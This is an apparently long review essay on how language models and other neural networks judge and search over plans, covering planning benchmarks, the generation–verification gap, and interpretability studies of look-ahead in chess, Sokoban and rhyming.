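Stechly and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about language models from complexity theory. A conventional program needs far fewer steps to check a plan than to find one. But if a language model answers by approximate retrieval, recalling and adapting text that resembles the question, this difference would be irrelevant, because recalling a verdict would be no easier than recalling a plan.

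The results on the renamed problems support this view. Checking plans for these problems is as complex as checking plans for the ordinary ones, but GPT-4 rejected 97.1% of correct plans for the renamed problems, compared with 15.5% for the ordinary ones.

The Game of 24 is evidence that GPT-4 does more than recall similar text when it judges an answer. GPT-4 solved only 5% of the puzzles in one attempt, but it judged 87% of 4,100 proposed expressions correctly. The judging test included easier puzzles than the solving test, but this should matter little for checking, since every expression contains just four numbers. Recall alone would not easily explain why GPT-4 was so much better at judging than at solving. It seems to have worked out the arithmetic, though not reliably. When the expression equaled 24, GPT-4 calculated 24 in 81.6% of cases but approved only 79.1%, so it sometimes calculated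 correctly and then gave the wrong verdict.

A short checking procedure thus helps a model that can carry it out. GPT-4 could do this for arithmetic and familiar blocks problems, but not for colourings or problems with unfamiliar words. Whether a model can follow a procedure depends on its training and on how much it writes before answering. Stechly and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and both have changed since then.

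Later results on plan checking support this. Kokel and colleagues trained Granite 8B, a small open model from IBM, on questions about eight kinds of planning problem. Its accuracy on yes/no questions about whether a plan was valid rose from 45% to 100% on those kinds of problem, and from 46% to 80% on five kinds it had not trained on. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with no special training in planning, could name the first impossible action in a faulty plan 93% of the time.

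### Which judgements are hardest

Both of those results come from ACPBench and its successor. ACPBench has seven types of question about 13 kinds of planning problem, in yes/no and multiple-choice form. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adds an eighth type and makes the questions open-ended, because a planner in practice is not given a short list of options. Programs mark the answers, sometimes by running a full planner.

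The questions cover all four senses of judging an action, and some that fall in between:

| The model has to | What it judges | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every action allowed now | Permission | 25% | 44% | 39% |
| List everything an action changes | Immediate result | 78% | 89% | 76% |
| Find the first impossible action in a plan | Complete plan | 62% | 26% | 93% |
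| Remove needless actions from a plan | Complete plan | 54% | 46% | – |
| Name a fact that can never become true | Possible futures | 32% | 66% | 57% |
| Name an action that can never become allowed | Possible futures | 1% | 12% | 7% |
| Name a fact that every plan must make true | Possible futures | 29% | 56% | 54% |
| Name an action that brings the goal one step closer | Action value | 55% | 80% | – |

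GPT-4o and o1-preview are OpenAI models from 2024, and o1-preview was one of the first to write a long chain of thought before answering. The figures for Qwen3.5-27B come from Huang and colleagues, who also let it reason before answering.

The tasks that Kokel and colleagues gave to language models were not ranked in difficulty as complexity theory would predict. Listing the allowed actions was the second hardest task for the models, although it takes only one simple comparison per action. Choosing an action that shortens the remaining distance to the goal is in general as hard as finding the shortest plan, but o1-preview did it correctly four times out of five.

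The low scores are partly due to strict marking, which gives a list of allowed actions no credit if one action is missing or wrong. On ACPBench's yes/no questions, Kokel and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly judged whether a single action was allowed 96.9% of the time. A judge with that accuracy, making independent errors on 44 candidate actions, would get the complete list right about 25% of the time, which is GPT-4o's score. But even with partial credit, o1-preview reached only 57%.

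The question about the next action is easier to get right, because any action that reduces the distance to the goal counts as correct. Most states in the benchmark have fewer than ten allowed actions, and several may be equally good. The problems may also suit simple strategies, as block stacking does. Kokel and colleagues found that the accuracy of another model, DeepSeek V3, generally fell as the goal got further away, but rose at longer distances in two kinds of problem where a random guess would rarely be right. In one of these, which involves ferrying cars to their destinations one at a time, there is usually an obvious next step however many cars are left.

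If errors were independent, a model with 80% accuracy per step would choose a good action at all ten steps of a plan only 11% of the time. It could still reach the goal by a longer route if its mistakes were reversible.

o1-preview scored only 26% on plan checking, apparently for a trivial reason. In 86% of its wrong answers, its number for the faulty step was one too high or one too low. Counting those answers as correct would raise its score to about 90%. The smaller o1-mini scored 78% without this adjustment.

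The scores of some reasoning models may also understate their ability, because the models may have run out of tokens before answering. Kokel and colleagues limited answers to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for two models, although o1-preview had used several thousand on average for the multiple-choice questions in the earlier benchmark. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, scored 5% on listing allowed actions, while DeepSeek V3, which does not, scored 21%.

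Judging an immediate result is easiest once the action has taken place. Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026), in *As Expected?*, had agents write several actions at a time, each with a short description of the expected outcome. After each action, a program compared the expected outcome with what the agent observed, and the agent replanned if they did not match. In 300 examples from ALFWorld, the text game of household chores, a program that compared the two texts by meaning agreed with human labels every time. On images, a model that can read pictures had 89% precision and 87% recall. The method used 29% to 35% fewer tokens than choosing one action at a time, with about the same success. But as the paper notes, an action can have the expected outcome and still be part of a bad strategy.

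### Questions about possible futures

Naming an action that can never become allowed was the hardest task for almost every model. The answer has to hold for every state the agent could reach, not just a few. An action may also be impossible because it needs several facts to be true at once, even if each could be true separately.

Even the few correct answers involved little look-ahead. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers, nine were "None", meaning that every action could become possible, and four relied on the fact that a block can't be stacked on or lifted off itself.

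Huang and colleagues asked whether such questions are simply harder or call for a separate ability. They tested open models from three families, with up to 27 billion parameters, and fitted statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version that balanced fit and simplicity best, each language model has two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question has two difficulties, b₁ and b₂. The probability of a correct answer is

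σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Because the two factors are multiplied, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. For example, the question about impossible actions has a typical second difficulty of 3.63. A language model with a second ability of zero would answer it correctly at most 2.6% of the time, however high its first ability.

Listing allowed actions, predicting immediate results and checking plans depended most on the first ability, though listing allowed actions also depended fairly heavily on the second. The three questions about possible futures depended most on the second. Larger models and models that wrote a chain of thought had more of the first ability, but the second hardly changed. Among the Qwen3.5 models, a chain of thought raised the first ability by 1.81 units and lowered the second by 0.39. Giving the models files for recording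 visited states and dead ends also did not help, and seven of eight models did no better overall than with an ordinary chain of thought.

Huang and colleagues call the second ability structural enumeration, because it seems to involve going through the possible states. To test this, they gave Qwen3.5-27B the complete set of reachable facts or states for each problem. Its accuracy at naming a fact that can never become true rose from 57% to 70%. When they asked it to write a program to list the states, its accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly or listed the wrong states.

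Even with the complete information in its prompt, the model named an impossible action only 10% of the time, up from 7%. The researchers had already listed the states, so listing them can't have been the main obstacle. The study also left out the largest commercial models, which may have more of the second ability.

### Measuring the gap between generating and verifying

The difference between a model's accuracy at judging answers it is given and its accuracy at producing its own is often called the generation–verification gap. A large gap helps a system that proposes actions and then judges them, because the judging step can identify good actions that the system's first guess would miss.

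Models scored much lower on the harder version of ACPBench than on the original. GPT-4o was 96.9% accurate at judging whether a given action was allowed but listed all the allowed actions correctly only 25% of the time. For o1-preview, the corresponding figures for actions that can never become allowed were 72.5% and 12%. In 2026 Huang and colleagues measured this gap across their models as accuracy on yes/no questions minus accuracy on open-ended ones.

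This definition exaggerates the gap, because guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right and almost no open-ended ones. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its yes/no accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1.

The table applies this correction to the results of Huang and colleagues, with gaps in percentage points.

| Question about | Open-ended | Yes/no | Yes/no without guesses | Original gap | Corrected gap |
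|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a plan is valid | 45.5% | 71.3% | 42.6% | 25.8 | −2.9 |
| What an action changes | 46.0% | 85.3% | 70.6% | 39.3 | 24.6 |
| Which facts are reachable | 29.1% | 75.2% | 50.4% | 46.1 | 21.3 |
| Which facts every plan needs | 24.5% | 76.8% | 53.6% | 52.3 | 29.1 |
| Which actions are allowed | 15.5% | 81.7% | 63.4% | 66.2 | 47.9 |
| Which actions can become allowed | 2.9% | 62.5% | 25.0% | 59.6 | 22.1 |

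After the correction, judging is still easier than answering in five of the six cases. The exception is plan validity, where the model has to check someone else's plan in both forms of the question, so there is no reason to expect a gap.

The correction also weakens one of the paper's findings. Huang and colleagues report that the gap grows with the second kind of difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.94. With the corrected gaps, the correlation falls to 0.54, which could easily be due to chance with only six types of question. On actions that can become allowed, the models had trouble judging as well as answering, and much of the original gap came from lucky guesses.

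For a planner, the most important gap would be between a model's ability to propose a good action and its ability to recognise one. ACPBench does not measure this gap because its question about the next action exists only in open-ended form.

Models may also have information relevant to a verdict that they don't use. Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal numbers as input, to tell whether a proposed answer was valid. Averaged over the Qwen3.5 models, the probe was right 66% of the time and the models' own verdicts were right 50% of the time. On questions about what an action changes, the probe was right 88% of the time, and in 45% of cases the probe was right and the model was wrong. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on examples labelled with the correct verdict and the models were not.

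### When the criterion is vague

A program can determine the right answer in all these tests, but not for many real decisions. For example, choosing which research project to pursue means estimating an action value, which nobody can compute exactly because a project's worth depends on what it leads to.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research. The test matters for plans to automate such research, because models would then have to decide what is worth trying. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

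At first, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals for a question preferred the same one only 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers had discussed and felt strongly confident about. The final test contains 92 pairs in which one such researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

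The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. Almost all the others scored within the range expected from guessing, which for so few pairs is about 40% to 60%. Luck could also explain the top score, because if all 19 models in the study guessed independently, at least one would reach 60% roughly half the time.

Other results suggest that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Baig and colleagues found that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a separate test where it scored one proposal at a time. It agreed with the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. To average 60% overall, it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, which is well below chance.

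Baig and colleagues traced this weakness to the criterion the judges used. They had instructed the judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. But when both proposals addressed the same question, the models' written reasons suggested that this had decided their choice 42% of the time, compared with 5% for other pairs. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. The errors therefore came partly from using the wrong criterion, not only from failing to predict how the research would turn out.

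Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the probability that a model assigned to its preferred choice by up to 25 percentage points. Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggested that they used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked.

Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance on TASTE, which tests judgement.

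It is less clear what a low score means, because the labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposed projects to see which produced better results. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, three for each of five questions, which is six minutes per proposal before any discussion. When a model disagrees with such quick judgements, either the model or the researchers could be wrong about the research.

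## What has been found inside networks that look ahead

Amortised choice can also produce good moves, so some researchers look for signs of planning in a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The easy-judging argument requires a network to score several candidates against a criterion, but a network can look ahead in weaker ways. It might represent one future and prepare for it, or represent several without scoring them by what they lead to.

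### Probing, patching and ablation

Huang and colleagues used a kind of classifier called a probe. A probe can show that a network's activations contain information, such as a future move, but not that the network uses it.

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations for one input with those for a slightly different input. If the output changes, the replaced activations affect it, although researchers still have to work out what they represent.

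Ablation means removing part of a network's computation, usually by setting some numbers to zero. If performance falls, the network depended on that part. But damage in many places can lower performance, so researchers also need to remove other parts for comparison.

Researchers can also steer a network by adding to its activations. This shows what a representation can do when it is strong, but not how much the network normally relies on it.

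### Future moves in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network of Leela Chess Zero without the program's search. The network alone has a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a language model treats a token, so researchers can examine the activations for each square separately.

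To find positions that are hard to judge at a glance, the team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller version of Leela did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The paper counts each player's moves separately, so the checkmate is the third move.

To find out where Leela represents the third move, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the smaller network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. The changed square mattered most in the early layers, and the square where the first move lands in the last ones. In the middle layers, the square where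 the third move lands was unusually important, even though that move had not been played yet.

The researchers measured these effects in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela gives to the correct first move. Patching the third-move square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the first-move square, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

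Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third-move square to the first-move square. A single number controls how much it carries between these two squares. Setting this number to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together.

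Other heads connect squares according to how a piece moves, such as squares a knight's move apart. The researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from passing on information from the square it would move to. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Leela apparently uses these heads to work out what the piece could do once it reaches that square.

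Finally, a probe identified the third-move square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, also found signs of the fifth and seventh moves (the player's own third and fourth). The probe was far less accurate for the seventh move than for earlier ones, but still more accurate than on a random network. Patching the squares of the opponent's replies had little effect on its own, although Cruz could decode those replies to some extent with probes.

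These experiments are good evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult puzzles, but most of them follow only one line of play. In an interview with Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that Leela might recognise a promising checkmate and prepare for it, or it might consider several first moves and evaluate each by its best follow-up. The paper's experiments do not distinguish between these two explanations.

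Jenner also mentioned an unpublished test on a few puzzles with two winning first moves. Leela still evaluated the position as winning when the researchers disrupted one of the moves, but not when they disrupted both. A network that took the maximum of two scores would behave this way, but Jenner's team never ran the test on a large set of puzzles.

Cruz studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of about 50%. Patching the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line. This is partly automatic, because the probabilities of all moves add up to 100%, but it also suggests that each first move gets support from its own continuation. The head in layer 12 seems to carry information back separately for each line. It can do this with one set of weights because the two lines use different squares. Mallen's argument about copied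 circuits favours this arrangement.

Leela thus seems to represent more than one future and to choose between them, but the support for a move may not measure how good its continuation is. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, and found that the head favours the best line even in puzzles where Leela chooses another move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined "forgotten" puzzles to test whether Leela's look-ahead fails in them or works but is overridden, and concluded that learned priors, meaning general preferences from training, can override it. If so, a network can find a good continuation and still choose its move on other grounds.

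### Plans that form and change in a Sokoban agent

Researchers have watched a network build its plan in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network, called DRC, learned from rewards alone, with no model of the game and no search program. It runs its three layers three times before each move, which gives it nine layers of sequential computation. It also keeps its activations from one move to the next, which gives it a memory that a single pass through a transformer lacks.

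Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

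The researchers then tested whether these plans control what the agent does. They built levels with a short and a long route and steered the agent's activations towards the long one. Steering in the third layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for steering of similar strength in random directions.

The researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. During these rounds, the plan they decoded with the probes came closer to what the agent later did. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that six such thinking steps increased the success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate dropped slightly beyond 16 steps. The benefit was greatest in levels with long solutions. Without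 extra time, the agent tended to put the first box on a target too early in levels where this could block the others.

The agent also learned to walk in circles before moves it could not undo, which gave it more time to compute. Its plan changed 60% faster while it circled. Extra computation improves its decision, so the agent meets Garfinkel's criterion for planning. Bush and colleagues found that this benefit appeared in training at about the same time as the internal plans.

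A network's plan can improve with extra thinking time even if the network doesn't compare alternatives. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value. They looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one. The benefit of extra thinking was also unrelated to how many states the search program A* had to examine in a level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense.

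A later analysis found something closer to a comparison. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the network's weights. The network stores its plans in grids, with one number for each square of the board. Each grid represents a direction, and a high number in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right. The plan develops as follows:

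1. The network starts short paths next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends each path a few squares at a time, preferring to continue straight ahead.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another path can take over.
4. If two paths compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

The researchers tested the last step by removing the connections through which the paths suppress each other. Both paths then stayed active. They found the same kind of competition in four other networks they had trained separately.

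The numbers in the grids resemble action values in some ways. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the agent usually chooses the option with the higher number. But they do not reflect a path's length, although the agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects the box to the target sooner and can then suppress the longer one. The researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. When two paths are equally good, a built-in preference for some directions over others determines which one the agent takes.

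This agent comes closer than Leela to the mechanism in the easy-judging argument, since we can see both the competing candidates and how one of them wins. But the competition is more like a race than a comparison of finished scores. The network judges paths while it is still building them and never has to calculate their lengths, so in Sokoban judging and searching are parts of the same process.

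Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues present the agent as a real example of mesa-optimisation, which supports Hubinger's claim that training can produce networks that search. The agent is weaker evidence about transformers, because its method depends on running the same layers many times. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network that does not run its layers repeatedly.

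### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming poems can be used to test whether a language model looks ahead, much like future moves in a board game. If a line has to end in a rhyme, the model can choose the rhyming word when it reaches the end of the line, or choose it earlier and write the line to lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls the first strategy improvisation and the second planning.

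In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke its activations down into features, patterns that each stand for roughly one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing or adding such features changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

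Claude therefore had at least two candidate endings available at once. The experiment shows that the chosen word shapes the line. It does not show that the model compared the lines it could write for each ending. The features for both words became active because the words fit the rhyme, and the model can check rhyme without looking ahead. The team also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined.

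### A stricter definition of planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that researchers have often been too quick to speak of planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict its later tokens from its activations, but the model need not plan anything. They set two conditions, as does *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*. A model plans a word if it has an internal representation of the word that

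- causes it to write the word later on (forward planning), and
- causes it to write something beforehand that makes the word fit (backward planning).

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". This meets the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple case that can meet both conditions. Hanna and Ameisen gave models from the open Qwen3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" correctly, a model has to take into account that the word after it will be "accountant". The smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Only the model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct.

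In sentences where "an" was correct, removing the features for the planned word made the models less likely to write "an". Where a model had failed, making these features five times as strong greatly improved the results. The features had almost no effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because the models tend to write "a" anyway.

The "accountant" feature works largely through other features, including some that promote the right article, rather than by promoting the token "an" directly. When the researchers changed it while holding all the other features fixed, the effect was much weaker.

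In a similar test, models had to choose "is" or "are" before stating how many dogs were left. Smaller models could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". They did not use the number to choose the verb, much like the agents in the first section whose better predictions did not help them act.

The a/an test shows planning by the strict definition, but only a word or so ahead and towards a single outcome. The test doesn't require the model to compare "accountant" with other words based on what would follow each, and it provides no evidence that the model does so.

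### Rhymes without much preparation

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for longer plans in rhyming couplets. They gave the models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. Features for the required sound were active at the end of the first line. Near the end of the second line, the model used those earlier features to find a rhyming word.

The larger models showed forward planning, since steering these features towards a different sound changed the rhyme as intended in about 40% of cases. To test for backward planning, where earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from second lines written with and without steering. They then had the model complete both versions while steering it towards the new rhyme. Backward planning should have made the steered lines easier to complete, but the model produced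 the new rhyme about equally often in both.

These models represent the rhyme sound a line needs but do little to prepare for it. In the largest model, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was sometimes active before the model wrote "in the night". Steering with these features sometimes produced a whole phrase leading up to the word, but the features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

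Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models may plan so little partly because of teacher forcing, since a model trained this way never has to deal with the results of its own poor preparation. They expect a model to face more pressure to plan when it learns from its own output through reinforcement learning, which developers now use widely.

A later paper, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), studied couplets in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and could do so better in larger models. But patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information when it wrote the rhyme. In the other models, the information apparently had no effect.

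*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering can change the rhymes many models write or the answers they give to questions. This does not contradict Ma and Rui, because steering can make a representation much stronger than it normally is, and a model may be able to use a planned word without usually doing so.

None of these studies found a language model scoring several continuations against a criterion in one forward pass. They don't rule it out, because the couplets can be completed without such scoring and the models studied are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Results from Hanna and Ameisen and from Ma and Rui suggest that larger models represent future words more clearly, so newer models may plan further ahead.

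### Finding a path through a graph

Comparing options is more useful for finding a path than for writing a rhyme. *Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) proposed a research programme called AlgEval, in which researchers first list the algorithms a model might use for a task and then look for traces of each in its activations. For path-finding, the candidates include amortised inference, depth-first search and breadth-first search, which examines every point one step away, then every point two steps away, and so on.

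The same researchers tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?* (2025). They read off which points of the graph the model represented in each layer, and the order matched neither of the two search algorithms. The model's attention shifted gradually towards the correct path as it processed the prompt, and its representations of the goal and of a competing point moved further apart from layer to layer.

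Eberle and colleagues conclude that the model seems to shift gradually towards an answer, and probably does not use an accurate map of the graph or search it step by step. As with the competing paths in Sokoban, one option gains on another, but the researchers did not identify a score that decides between them.

However, a network can search systematically without using breadth-first or depth-first search. The small transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained did, and their activations, like Llama's, would not show the order of either algorithm. The result for Llama therefore rules out these two algorithms, but not every other way of working out where a path leads.

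### Looking ahead while writing

When a model writes out its reasoning, it could settle on the answer first and then write towards it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested this by tracking how strongly a model's activations indicated its final answer as it wrote. When the model had to count digits and say whether the total was odd or even, the probability of the final answer stayed flat until it had finished counting, then rose sharply. When the task was to find a path or cycle in a graph, the answer likewise appeared in the activations only once the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

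An early hint of the answer sometimes appeared on questions that depend more on meaning than on a series of steps. The paper attributes this to matching familiar patterns rather than to precise planning.

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found a similarly short range in Llama and Qwen models that were generating random samples. Their activations contained much less information about distant future tokens than about near ones. Predictions of later tokens from these activations improved as more of a model's own output accumulated in its context, explaining nearly 80% of the variation in those tokens for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. A model's earlier output can therefore make its next steps more settled, even if it began without a detailed plan.

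## Experiments that separate judging from searching

A language model may plan badly because it misjudges its options or because it never considers the right one. Its activations rarely show which problem occurred. Experiments can distinguish the two by having a program either score the options while the model decides where to search, or run the search while the model scores the options. Proposing candidate actions is a third task, which some experiments vary separately.

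### A program scores, the model searches

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave language models exact scores and a limited number of queries. In each round, the model names a point and a program returns its true score. Only the best score found by the end counts. There are three tasks:

- In HillSearch, the points are numbers from 0 to 10, and the scores form a curve with seven low hills and one narrow peak about four times as high or more.
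- In TreeSearch, the points form a tree of 772 nodes, and the model can query only neighbours of nodes it has already reached. Some branches score well near the start and then barely improve, while others start low and rise steadily to the highest scores.
- In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 variables to true or false and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition on four variables, so an assignment that fails it can't get more than a third of the maximum.

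The researchers compared the models with programs a few lines long. The program for HillSearch uses 80% of its queries on points spread over the whole range and the rest on points close to the best one so far. The program for TreeSearch picks nodes at random but favours those whose parent scored well. The program for MaxSatSearch tries random assignments for half its queries, then changes one variable at a time in the best assignment. The table shows average scores with 48 queries, as a share of the maximum.

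| Searcher | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5, one run | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, four runs of 12 queries | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one run | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four runs of 12 queries | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.63 |

In single runs, all ten model configurations scored below the program in all three tasks. Wrong scores can't be the reason, because the scores were exact. Qwen2.5-7B, whose failures the researchers examined closely, kept querying points around a low hill, followed a branch to its end once it had entered it, and changed only a few variables at a time. In MaxSatSearch, small changes give no sign of getting closer to the repeated condition. The program's 24 random assignments meet it at least once with a probability of

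1 − (15/16)²⁴ ≈ 79%.

Splitting the queries among independent runs usually helped, although a single run could make all the same queries. JafariRaviz and colleagues explain this by diminishing returns within a run. Suppose the probability of success is proportional to the square root of the number of queries, and a run of 48 succeeds 20% of the time. A run of 12 then succeeds 10% of the time, and the probability that at least one of four such runs succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

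Replacing the history with a summary every few rounds also helped Qwen2.5-7B, whose best scores rose to 0.62, 0.82 and 0.66. The summaries contained no new information, but they did part of the searching by pointing out variables that the model had hardly varied and gaps in the range.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more, but the smaller GPT-5 mini scored lower on all three tasks when it reasoned longer.

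The supplied scores apply only to points a model has already visited, whereas exact action values would have led it straight to the best end point of the tree. The models therefore still had to judge which unexplored option to query next, and they did this badly.

### Learning to search from supplied scores

*Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) supplied the model with scores that do contain information about later rewards. In one task, a hidden tree has six levels, two branches at every junction, and rewards at eight of its 64 end points. When the model visits a node, a program reveals the node's children and a noisy estimate of the average reward that random walks from there would reach. The model only has to choose which unvisited node to visit next.

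Qwen3-8B found the highest reward about as often as a program that chose at random. When it reasoned first, it did worse.

Kim and colleagues trained small, eight-layer transformers to do the task using recorded searches by several algorithms, and each network performed about as well as the algorithm it imitated. One of the algorithms was a form of Monte Carlo tree search, the procedure AlphaGo uses. The network that imitated it often made different choices but did equally well. The networks also handled somewhat longer searches and deeper trees than those in training, though their performance fell as the difference grew.

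The researchers also proved that a simplified transformer can carry out a greedy search with three layers and this form of Monte Carlo tree search with twelve, if its width grows with the length of the search. Choosing among scored options therefore takes few sequential steps. Qwen3-8B's weakness in this task probably comes from its training rather than a lack of layers.

In the last experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on searches that followed links from a starting academic paper to a target paper. This time the model also proposed and scored the options. The table shows how often it succeeded with and without a program that chose where to look.

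| Who chooses where to look | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 26.2% | 50.0% |
| A search program | 28.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the improvement from training must come from better proposals or scores, because training raised success by 26 points even when the program chose where to look. Kim and colleagues instead present the improvement as evidence that training can bring out a model's ability to search. Replacing the model's choices with the program's added only two to five points, which is within the margin of error. Choosing where to look therefore made little difference here, although it held the model back in the hidden tree.

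### The model judges, a program searches

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, let a program run the search and had GPT-4 propose and judge the candidates. For the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes first calculations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. In separate queries, GPT-4 judges whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. It answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times for each candidate.
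3. The program keeps the five most promising candidates and drops the rest.
4. It repeats this for the second and third calculations. Here 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24.

In the second step, GPT-4 judges possible futures, partly by trying a few combinations and partly by checking whether the numbers are too small or too large.

On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with a single chain of thought and 74% with the tree. Keeping only one candidate at each step of the tree still solved 45%. For a fairer comparison, GPT-4 wrote 100 chains of thought per puzzle, and a puzzle counted as solved if any chain was correct, which amounts to having a perfect judge pick the answer. This solved 49% and cost 47 cents per puzzle, against 74 cents for the tree. About 60% of the single chains had already failed at the first calculation, and they couldn't recover because a chain never goes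 back.

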